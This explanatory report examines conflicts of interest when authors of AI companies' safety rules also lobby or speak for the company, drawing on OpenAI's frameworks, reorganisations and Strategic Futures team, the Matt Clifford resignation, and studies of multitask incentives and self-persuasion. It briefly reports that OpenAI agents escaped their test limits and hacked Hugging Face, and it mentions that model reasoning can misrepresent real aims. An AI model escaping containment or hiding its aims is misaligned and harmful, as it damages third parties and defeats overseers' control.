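# Conflicts of interest when the authors of AI safety rules also represent the company

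## What is the conflict of interest?

AI companies publish rules about how they will test, restrict and release their models. Some of the people who write or approve those rules also lobby for the company, brief reporters or speak for it in public, and others report to a manager who does. The rules should slow the company down when a model is dangerous. Public affairs, the part of a company that deals with the press, public opinion, governments and legislation, should get others to view the company favorably. When one person or one chain of managers is responsible for both, there is a conflict of interest, as doctors, lawyers and ethicists have defined the term for other professions.

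Suppose an employee of an AI company has to draft a capability threshold, which defines how good a model must be at something dangerous, such as hacking, before the company has to delay it and add protections. In four months the same employee will defend the company's next launch to reporters and legislators. The employee knows roughly what the new model can do. It can break into well-protected systems with occasional human help. The launch will go ahead on time if the threshold covers only models that need no help, but it will be delayed if the threshold also covers models that need occasional help. Experts could defend either wording, and nobody has pressured the employee to pick one.

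The employee is hypothetical, but thresholds do have this kind of force. OpenAI's rules include a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and in early August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached it. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the rules, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. A rewrite can tighten or loosen rules, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented that month's changes as a strengthening.

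On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. "Many", "well-protected" and "each step" all leave room for judgement. At the end of the month, OpenAI held back its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

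### Primary and secondary interests

The terms usually used to describe conflicts of interest come from medicine. *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), by the political theorist Dennis Thompson in the New England Journal of Medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The professional's duties determine the primary interest, such as the patient's health for a doctor or valid results for a researcher. The secondary interest is usually legitimate and may be a necessary part of the work. Rules on conflicts of interest mostly target money, which is easier to measure than other interests but no more corrupting.

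Sixteen years later a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, an adviser to government on health, adopted this scheme with one useful change. Its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) refers to circumstances that create a risk of distorted judgement, whereas Thompson wrote of conditions that "tend" to distort it. The committee also counted professional advancement and personal recognition as secondary interests, so a conflict can exist without any payment.

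For the employee writing the threshold, the primary interest is a sound judgement about when a model is too dangerous to release with its current protections. The secondary interests are a successful launch, a text that is easy to defend to a hostile reporter, and perhaps the good opinion of whoever runs the press office. These secondary interests are legitimate, since companies need people who can explain their products to legislators.

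The Institute of Medicine distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which nobody can say in advance which of two duties comes first. A doctor faces a conflict of obligation when choosing between a patient's confidentiality and warning someone the patient may infect. A company might argue that writing safety rules while explaining the product is also a conflict of obligation, since both are duties. But a safety rule's stated purpose is to limit risk, and that purpose takes priority over making the rule easy to defend in the press.

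Lawyers define conflicts of interest more broadly. In their usage, a person whose two jobs make competing demands has a conflict even if neither job ranks above the other, as when an attorney represents both plaintiff and defendant. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, the legal scholar Marc Rodwin disputes the idea that the concept lacked an agreed definition, arguing that law and public policy had long had a clear one.

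### A risk, not a finding of bias

Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a conflict of interest describes a person's situation. It exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, so even the most scrupulous person in the same job would have one. Saying that someone has a conflict is therefore not an accusation, though people tend to hear it as one. Someone who bends a decision for gain has committed some form of misconduct, which calls for different procedures.

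The committee gives practical reasons for not simply asking whether the person was biased. Professional work consists of many small judgements, and reviewing them all would be slow and intrusive and would seldom reveal a motive. People can also be influenced without noticing, so a sincere denial is less informative than it sounds.

Judging the finished decision on its merits is not enough, because many of the people who depend on it lack the knowledge to do so, and those who have the knowledge may only find the fault after the damage is done. Close calls are the hardest to judge, because an outsider who reads the final threshold sees one defensible wording and cannot tell that another was considered. A dual role, in which one person or team both writes the rules and represents the company, therefore does not prove that the rules are weak, but the conflict may have done harm even if the rules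 are good.

The committee's criteria for judging how severe a conflict is also apply fairly well to AI companies. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. The possible harm grows with the importance of the primary interest and the number of people the decision affects, and accountability reduces it. The threshold-drafter's conflict is severe by most of these criteria: the relationship is a full-time job, the discretion over wording is wide, and a misused model could hurt people with no connection to the company. A company could most easily improve accountability, by having someone independent review the draft. The committee adds that such reviewers must have no conflicts of their own.

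It is hard for an organisation to review its own conflicts of interest impartially. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a chapter of an Institute of Medicine report, defines an institutional conflict as one that arises when an institution's own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, pose a risk of undue influence on decisions about its primary interests. For example, a university has such a conflict if it holds shares in a drug company and also tests the company's drug. Someone higher up who gains nothing can usually review an individual's conflict, but when the conflict is institutional, the people higher up may depend on the institution's finances for their reputations and tenure. The Institute of Medicine committee therefore wanted the governing body, which sits above the executives, to take charge.

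The definition has to be broadened somewhat to cover an AI company, because the committee had universities, hospitals and professional societies in mind. The committee attaches primary interests to activities, so the definition can apply even though a shareholder could say that a company's primary interest is profit. A company that publishes a safety rule is offering a judgement about risk for others to rely on, whatever its other purposes. A company's structure can also create the same problem with nobody's private money involved. If the safety team's manager is also the head of public affairs, that is an institutional conflict too, though in a wider sense than the committee's.

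### The documents and their readers

The threshold in the example would be part of a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required tests and protections. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI does not release a model at "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

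Engineers and executives work from such a framework, and regulators increasingly do too. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to show how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. Legislators have an interest too. After OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the UK parliament's science committee, wrote to the government on 4 September to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

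Two other kinds of safety rule govern everyday use. A model behaviour document describes how a model should respond to people, including what it should refuse and whose instructions it should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Staff need the document to train and test the model, and users can check the model's conduct against it. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model and gives the company grounds to cut off those who break it.

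A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model to describe the safety tests and known risks. OpenAI has committed to publishing its findings under the Preparedness Framework with each frontier release. Outside researchers, reporters and business customers read system cards to learn whether a model is safe enough for their purposes and whether the company followed its own rules. The writer has to decide which results to include and how alarming to make them sound while the company is trying to sell the model. So a conflict of interest can arise in the report even if the underlying rule is good.

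### Public affairs and three degrees of overlap

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a policy and global affairs team of about 70 people. The company told The Stack, a technology news site, that the team's aim is to see that Anthropic "maintains productive relationships with governments in every region". Public affairs staff at any company do well when media coverage is favourable, new laws are acceptable to the company, and officials are willing to talk to it. Their managers presumably judge them by these results.

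The conflict of interest can also favor strict rules. A strict rule can be good publicity, and a lobbyist who wants to head off legislation may want to cite one. Public affairs staff would probably most like a rule that sounds strict but is vague about when it applies, and would be much less happy with one that will delay a launch on a known date.

The overlap between rule-writing and public affairs comes in three degrees, which differ in where the pressure enters.

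- The same person does both jobs. This is the employee of the example, who drafts the threshold while already imagining the questions at the press briefing. No one else needs to interfere.
- The rule-writer reports to the head of public affairs. The writer may never speak to a journalist, but the reporting line decides who sets the writer's tasks, pay and promotion. A draft that makes the boss's month harder has a cost even if the boss never mentions it.
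- Public affairs has sign-off, the power to approve, change or block a document before publication. The writers may sit in a separate department with a separate budget and still lose the sentence that mattered.

A company can have more than one of these arrangements at once, and they are hard to rank by harm. Sign-off mixes jobs the least, yet it can give public affairs the most direct control over the text. It may also leave evidence, since the drafts from before and after can be compared, whereas a dual role leaves no such drafts. Published rules sometimes show who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group of leaders from several functions recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Whether public affairs has a say depends on who those leaders are and whom they manage.

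Everyone who writes safety rules at an AI company draws a salary from it, and the company gains from launches, so there is reason not to expect disinterested rules from any such company, however it is organised. The three kinds of overlap add to this conflict. A safety researcher with no public affairs duties can write an inconvenient threshold and still have done their job well. With an overlap, that threshold counts against the other work of the writer, their manager or the approver.

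### Shares and public office

Employees who own shares in their company have a different, financial conflict. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of equity in a small biotechnology firm, whose value can rise sharply or disappear depending on the results of a single trial. An AI employee with shares may similarly stand to gain from a smooth launch, whether the employee writes safety rules, sells software or runs the canteen. Shares therefore don't explain what is special about a dual role, though they may make its conflict worse. The remedy also differs, because employees can sell their shares, but doing so doesn't change whom they report to. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, gave up a shareholding in the AI company Faculty Science while serving as a UK government adviser, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*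 (2024).

A later dispute about Clifford involved another kind of conflict, between a public office and a company job. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, much of it related to AI. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* pointed out that ARIA also holds a commercial licence with Anthropic. The agency's chair would therefore be working for one of its suppliers.

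Officials had known of the plan since 31 July and agreed terms for it in August. The main term was that Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The company said the same when questioned. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it also said ARIA's executives, not its chair, made the purchasing and programme spending decisions. But in her letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to manage.

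Three days later Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA, saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from its work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported, according to The Next Web, that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper, but under the Institute of Medicine's definition he could still have had a conflict of interest.

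The government asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), set stricter terms for those weeks. ARIA could not form new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on any use of the safeguards. A commentator at openDemocracy thought the original plan had been untenable because the chair would have access to confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Recusal keeps a person out of a decision but doesn't stop them from using what they already know, so the ministry's terms also barred Clifford from using ARIA's information to Anthropic's advantage.

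Clifford could at least recuse himself, since ARIA had other board members and most of its business did not concern Anthropic. The employee with the threshold cannot do the same without giving up one of the two jobs, because nearly every safety rule affects some launch that the company will have to defend.

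## Who writes safety rules and who speaks for the company at AI firms today?

OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which started in July 2026, is a plain example of a dual role because its responsibilities include both proposing legislation and shaping the company's internal governance. However, other parts of the company produce most of OpenAI's safety rules, under different managers and a formal approval procedure. OpenAI also changed those managers that summer.

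OpenAI's arrangements don't show how other AI companies operate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists oversight mechanisms and a procedure for updates among the features that companies' safety policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but notes that each policy is unique. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft would each have to be judged on their own documents and reporting lines. For instance, the size of Anthropic's policy and global affairs team, about 70 people, indicates how much public affairs work the company does, but not who drafts its safety rules or whether the policy team can change them.

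### Who drafts and approves OpenAI's rules

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, has no named authors. In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI announced a team, also called Preparedness, to lead work on the framework and do the research and monitoring behind it. When the company revised the framework in April 2025, it thanked "internal teams", outside researchers and industry peers. An outsider can therefore tell roughly which department did the work, but not who chose the wording of a threshold or what else that person did for the company.

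Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders that recommends safeguards, oversees the framework's design. The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It reviews any proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, but the final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates.

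The group has little power when leadership disagrees with it. Leadership appoints the members and the chair, and the members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. The chair makes the group's final decision when one is needed. The framework expressly denies the group the power to "filibuster", so leadership can also decide without it. Executives who dislike the group's advice can overrule it and choose other members when the terms end.

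The 2025 framework also did not name the group's members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from the week of the revision, reported this omission and added that, according to a company spokesperson, the group had been working under an employee named Agarwal for two months. Without the names, nobody outside the company can tell whether the group includes anyone from communications or government relations.

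The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. According to the same article, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. A spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

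The chief executive manages the people who write the safety rules and is also the company's most prominent representative, so the two functions are not fully separate when the chief executive makes the final decision. The same would be true at almost any company, and a rule that the chief executive had not approved would probably not bind anybody. It is more useful to ask how far below the chief executive the two functions stay separate. OpenAI's framework leaves this partly open, because it does not restrict whom the chief executive may designate to decide.

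The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document of May 2026, takes a different route. OpenAI's procedure allows these people to propose updates:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness
- the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel
- "executive leadership"

The legal department runs the process with "relevant internal stakeholders" and identifies the updates needed. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and the company must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The list doesn't name a public affairs post, though "executive leadership" or "stakeholders" could include one. The procedure doesn't explicitly give anyone the power of final approval.

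Public affairs staff can also influence this document by lobbying on the laws behind it. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, among other laws, and had lobbied on that act. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported that OpenAI had "successfully influenced" the transparency laws of both California and New York. The company's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that serve as a national standard while Congress fails to pass one. In September 2026, Lehane's global affairs team hired three more people for state policy, one of them to lead on cyber defence.

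The company helped shape a law and then published its own rules to comply with it. This falls outside the three degrees of overlap, because it could have happened without any lobbyist seeing a draft of the framework. A firewall around the drafters would not have prevented it.

### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one manager, Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report of a staff memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Heidecke's work had included the tests for dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework requires. By Stan's count, OpenAI had now moved its safety organisation under a research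 lead twice in less than two years.

This reporting line runs to research, not public affairs, which may give the rule-writers some protection from the press office, since a research manager presumably has less at stake in next week's coverage than a communications manager does. But it creates a related conflict of interest. A strict threshold can delay training runs as well as launches, and the rule-writers' manager is now also responsible for the research it would delay. The merger would therefore satisfy someone worried only about publicity, but not someone worried about commercial or scientific pressure in general.

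A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and commented that no single team now held "the whole picture". The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, put the denial at the top and conceded that it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

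In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects. The accounts differ mainly on whether those people still amount to a team. According to OpenAI, Jain is the one who has an overview of all the subjects.

The difference could still matter for the rules, because the head of Preparedness is one of the few people with a stated right to propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The spokesperson's statement, as Constantin quotes it, mentions leaders for three subjects but no head of Preparedness. If the post is vacant, nobody can use its right to propose changes until someone is appointed.

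All this happened while OpenAI was rewriting its main safety rules for a model that was already in training. In April 2025 the company had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. It announced the revision only on 18 August 2026, eleven days after determining that Astra might have reached that level. Most of the existing text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some of Astra's training and testing was on hold until it met tougher security standards, and whoever was drafting the new version must have known which model it would apply to first, which put them in much the same position as the hypothetical employee with the threshold.

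The August announcement lists only "OpenAI" as its author. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI explained that at the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its newest practices. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and OpenAI wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, was the public face of the August changes. He briefed reporters on the day and spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency". In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), he also answered a technical objection, that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent its real aims, by saying that OpenAI had designed its training to make this less likely. A spokesperson handled at least one commercial question, telling The Register that OpenAI would not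 pass the cost of safety monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

If Pachocki also drafted the changes, that would be a dual role, but the conflict would be mild. The Institute of Medicine's criteria treat a conflict as more severe when the relationship is longer and closer, and an expert who explains a rule at a briefing has a much smaller stake in its reception than someone who does public affairs all year. Reporters would also learn less if only the press office could talk to them. The new procedure gives public affairs no part in stopping a run. The most serious monitoring alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

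### The Strategic Futures team

Strategic Futures openly combines the two functions. Its leader, Dean Ball, had been a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House and then a think-tank scholar. He announced the job in June 2026 in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The small team would shape "frontier AI policy", by which Ball meant catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on the labour market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. It would work on both public-facing policy, such as proposals for legislation, and "internal governance within the lab". It would report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

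Proposing legislation is public affairs work, and internal governance includes how a company makes and enforces its safety rules. The mandate therefore fits the first degree of overlap, in which the same person or team does both jobs. It is less clear how much drafting the team does, since to "shape" internal governance could mean writing a threshold, commenting on someone else's, or designing the committee that approves it.

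Ball expected to work closely with technical staff, the Preparedness team, lawyers, executives, and policy staff from National Security and Global Affairs, which is Lehane's department. OpenAI's lobbyists and the people who assess its models would therefore both advise a team that works on internal governance. That may be sensible, since a legislative proposal is likely to be better if an engineer has read it. But it also gives the lobbyists regular access to the people working on internal rules, which they would not have if their only contact were a formal review.

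The second degree of overlap, a reporting line to the head of public affairs, is harder to establish. Kwon's title is strategy, and the announcement treats Global Affairs as a separate team without mentioning who manages Lehane. The arrangement therefore differs from Facebook's, where the lobbying department oversaw content rules. But Ball's manager is responsible for a team that does both kinds of work, and can reward the team for either.

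For the third degree, there is no sign that the team has a veto. The announcement doesn't give it sign-off over any document. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks mentions the team, but both predate it. Under the 2025 procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would still have to make a recommendation on any change Ball wanted, and the chief executive or a designee would make the decision.

Ball's reasons for joining explain why the mandate is so broad. His newsletter started from the ideas that the leading AI companies were a new kind of institution and that AI would become a tool of government. He later added a third, that the companies themselves would shape, if not fully make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. He thought most people underestimated how much the companies' internal governance would matter. But this remained "hopelessly abstract" from outside, and he concluded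 that he had to "go inside" to make it concrete. He added that this reflected his own career and that others could do good policy work from outside.

Ball had been thinking about such a move for a few months when OpenAI approached him. In Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, he said more specifically that he chose the company because many of the key breakthroughs of the last few years had come from there. He also called the job a chance to shape a "still-nascent institution". Kwon's statement to Axios covered risk and governance as well as policy. Kwon expected disagreements and wanted Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking".

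On this reasoning, the purpose of the job is to combine the two functions. If the companies' own decisions will matter as much as legislation, someone who cares about policy should want to influence both. The argument is serious, but it is about what Ball could learn and influence from inside, not about the risk that a secondary interest affects the rules. Someone can agree with Ball about where the power lies and still want different people to do the two jobs.

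So far, outsiders can follow the team's public work but not its internal work. The team launched a blog on 20 August, two days after OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety framework. In the first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) describes the team's "one overarching question" as how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency once AI is transformative. Ball's main worry is that automation could free governments from their historical need for the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The post doesn't discuss internal governance at OpenAI. This doesn't prove that the team had dropped that part of its mandate, since a company has obvious reasons to publish its thoughts on society and keep its internal advice private.

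Some of the principles in the post would apply to OpenAI's own rules as easily as to legislation. One is that a small but serious category of risks needs collective action that is "as narrow and modest as possible". Another is that high-stakes actions by AI systems should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. A team that argued publicly for narrow rules and then advised on how narrow the company's own rules should be would have a reason to keep the two positions consistent, whatever the merits of a particular rule.

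OpenAI already addresses some of the same subjects in its proposals to governments and its internal practices. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of OpenAI proposals to governments, covers monitoring, security and incident response at AI companies, and draws on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's August changes to its own practices also covered monitoring and security, and were partly a response to that incident. Someone drafting internal rules on these subjects would have to consider what the company had asked legislators to require.

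Ball also speaks in public, and not always to the industry's advantage. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. "I despise the silent consensus," he said, referring to what he saw as the industry's shared belief that machines will inevitably take over the running of society. He also expected people to build much of AI governance "in a state of crisis". Ball had secured editorial control over his personal writing as a condition of taking the job.

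Audiences may not distinguish Ball's views from OpenAI's. OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website in November, and *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) begins with a note that the views are his and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Crimson's headline had accurately called him an "OpenAI Executive". A disclaimer can tell readers that the opinions are Ball's, but they will still affect how people see OpenAI.

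The July merger keeps the staff who assess dangerous capabilities in a research department, at some distance from the lobbyists, but the creation of Strategic Futures gives a second group, under another executive, both a say in internal governance and a public policy job. If the two groups disagreed about a threshold, the formal procedure would favour the safety staff, because the Safety Advisory Group works in partnership with the head of the safety organisation. But the chief executive or a designee would make the decision and could side with either group.

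| Company and function | Who writes or proposes the rules | Reporting line and approval | Public role | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Preparedness team has driven the work; individual authors not disclosed | Safety teams report to Mia Glaese; Safety Advisory Group recommends, chief executive or designee decides, board can reverse | Chief scientist Jakob Pachocki briefed reporters on the August changes | 2023 to August 2026 |
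| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Safety, security, compliance and legal heads, the Safety Advisory Group or executive leadership may propose updates | Legal department runs the process; two boards oversee material changes; final approver not stated | No public affairs post named in the procedure | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Strategic Futures | Mandate to shape internal governance; share of drafting not disclosed | Dean Ball reports to Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer; no stated power of sign-off | Proposals for legislation, essays and lectures | June to November 2026 |
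| OpenAI, Global Affairs | No named role in either framework; its policy staff work with Strategic Futures | Chris Lehane leads the team | Lobbies governments | June to September 2026 |

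## How could speaking for a company change the rules a person writes?

A manager could order an author to weaken a safety rule, but speaking for the company can also affect the rule without an order. The company may reward the author more for good press than for careful thresholds. The author may come to believe the case they make in public, or may write with the next briefing in mind. The company may also have hired someone who already agreed with it. Economists and psychologists have studied parts of this, mostly in other professions. Each possibility would leave somewhat different signs in the published text.

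### What the job rewards

Economists often analyse jobs with several duties using a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper's opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher is likely to spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. Critics of such schemes argued for a fixed salary instead, and the model shows how they could be right.

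A company can measure the results of public affairs work more easily than those of safety work. It can count favourable articles, amended bills and smooth launches, but it can't easily tell a good safety threshold from a mediocre one, because the main result of a good threshold is that an accident doesn't happen.

In a simplified version of the model, the employee who drafts the hacking threshold puts effort e1 into rigour and effort e2 into the company's public standing. Each unit of effort earns a reward, b1 for rigour and b2 for public standing. The rewards include promotion and praise as well as pay, and b1 can also include the employee's own satisfaction at getting a rule right. The effort costs the employee

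½(e1² + e2²) + g·e1·e2

The last term links the two tasks. When g is above zero they compete, so that work on one makes further work on the other more costly. The employee keeps adding effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. This gives two equations, b1 = e1 + g·e2 and b2 = e2 + g·e1, and solving them gives

e1 = (b1 − g·b2) / (1 − g²)

as long as both efforts are positive.

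Let b1 be 0.4 and g be 0.5, which are illustrative values and not data from any company. If there is no reward for public standing, the employee ignores it and puts 0.4 into rigour. If the reward for public standing is 0.6, effort on rigour falls to about 0.13, a third of its earlier level, even though the reward for rigour hasn't changed. Total effort rises from 0.4 to about 0.67, so a manager would see the employee working harder. At a reward of 0.8 for public standing, the employee would stop working on rigour.

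The company could restore the original 0.4 by raising the reward for rigour to 0.6, but only if it can recognise rigour well enough to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer who can't measure a task can instead pay less for whatever competes with it. The employer can also split the job. In their model, it is best to give the hard-to-measure tasks to one worker and the easily measured ones to another, who then gets the stronger incentives.

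All this depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If g were zero, effort on rigour would stay at 0.4 whatever the reward for public work. The tasks might instead help each other, for example if explaining a rule to legislators taught its author where the rule was weak. With g at −0.5, raising the reward for public standing from zero to 0.6 would then increase effort on rigour from about 0.53 to 0.93. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their analysis of job design leaves out tasks that help each other, and that employers can't always separate tasks as neatly as the model assumes. Some competition between drafting and press work seems likely because working hours are limited, but how much is unknown.

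If speaking for the company left people less time to write a rule, the rule would probably be uneven. The passages that reporters read, such as the list of risks and the promise to hold back a dangerous model, would be polished, but the parts that take weeks of technical work would be thin. For example, a threshold might have no test procedure. An understaffed safety team would produce the same pattern, so the pattern would be stronger evidence that public work was the cause if the people who wrote the rule had been busy with it in the months before publication.

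The employee also has to look for evidence on both sides, because a threshold that is too strict delays useful products and one that is too lax allows the release of a dangerous model. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why one person may do this badly even without favouring either side. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument, an employer finds it easier to reward decisions than information, and findings on opposite sides cancel each other out.

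Suppose the employee gets a bonus whenever their research changes the planned threshold in either direction. They can search for reasons to tighten it, reasons to loosen it, or both, and each search has a 50% chance of finding something. Doing both searches gives the employee the same 50% chance of a bonus as doing one, because a quarter of the time both succeed, the findings cancel out, and the plan stays as it was. The employee therefore gains nothing from the second search, even though the company needs to know what it would find. A bonus for leaving the plan alone would be no better, since the employee could earn it without searching.

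Dewatripont and Tirole's solution is to hire two advocates with opposite causes, as in a courtroom. At an AI company, someone from the safety team would argue for a strict threshold, someone from public affairs or the product team against it, and a third person would decide. Beniers and colleagues add that the employer can pay the advocates less if they work in turn, but the decision then takes longer. Governments do this when spending ministries submit their budgets before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Beniers and colleagues also assume that advocates can't hide or invent evidence, which is optimistic for most workplaces.

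This is an argument against having one person make both cases. Public affairs staff could still argue as hard as they like. If one person did make both cases, the published rule would probably come with reasons for the chosen threshold and very little about the alternatives.

### Coming to believe the company's case

Even on a flat salary, the employee might change their mind, because people who have to argue for a position tend to move towards it. This is hard to show outside a laboratory, since a lobbyist who believes the company's case may have believed it before taking the job. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided this problem by studying four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random.

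The study covered 473 debaters and 19 motions, on subjects such as breaking up technology companies. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and filled in a survey just before they spoke. They estimated how likely certain factual statements, each convenient for one side, were to be true. They also estimated how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Leaving out the debater's own room separated confidence in the case from confidence in one's own speaking. Accurate answers improved the debater's chance of a cash prize.

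Before the draw, the two sides had the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and by 5.9 points on who would win in other debates. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because these gaps are between opposing sides, a typical debater had moved by perhaps half as much. The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The two sides' donations did not differ significantly before the debate, but a small gap appeared afterwards.

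An hour of listening to the other side did not close the gaps, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The more experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted only about half as much as the others', but their views on the strength of their case shifted just as much. Much of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day. Adjudicators, who know the debating world well, predicted the bias and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs. So the debating community seems to know about the bias but be unable to avoid it.

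The shift happened partly because debaters thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and apparently didn't allow for this when they judged the case. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explained 14% of the shift in beliefs about the facts and 44% of the shift in confidence. Similarly, an employee who spends Monday collecting reasons why the company's approach is responsible will have more arguments for that side in mind when revising the threshold on Tuesday.

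Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, came closer to a dual role by asking people to take a side first and be impartial afterwards. They put participants in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same file on a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Then they gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. The experimenters told them to be impartial and offered a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million.

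The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee, so they gained nothing from a high or low price, but the type of pay made no significant difference to the bias. In another version of the experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and some chatted with their clients beforehand while others never met them. The sellers' agents averaged $16.5 million and the buyers' agents $11.3 million, and whether they had met their clients made no significant difference.

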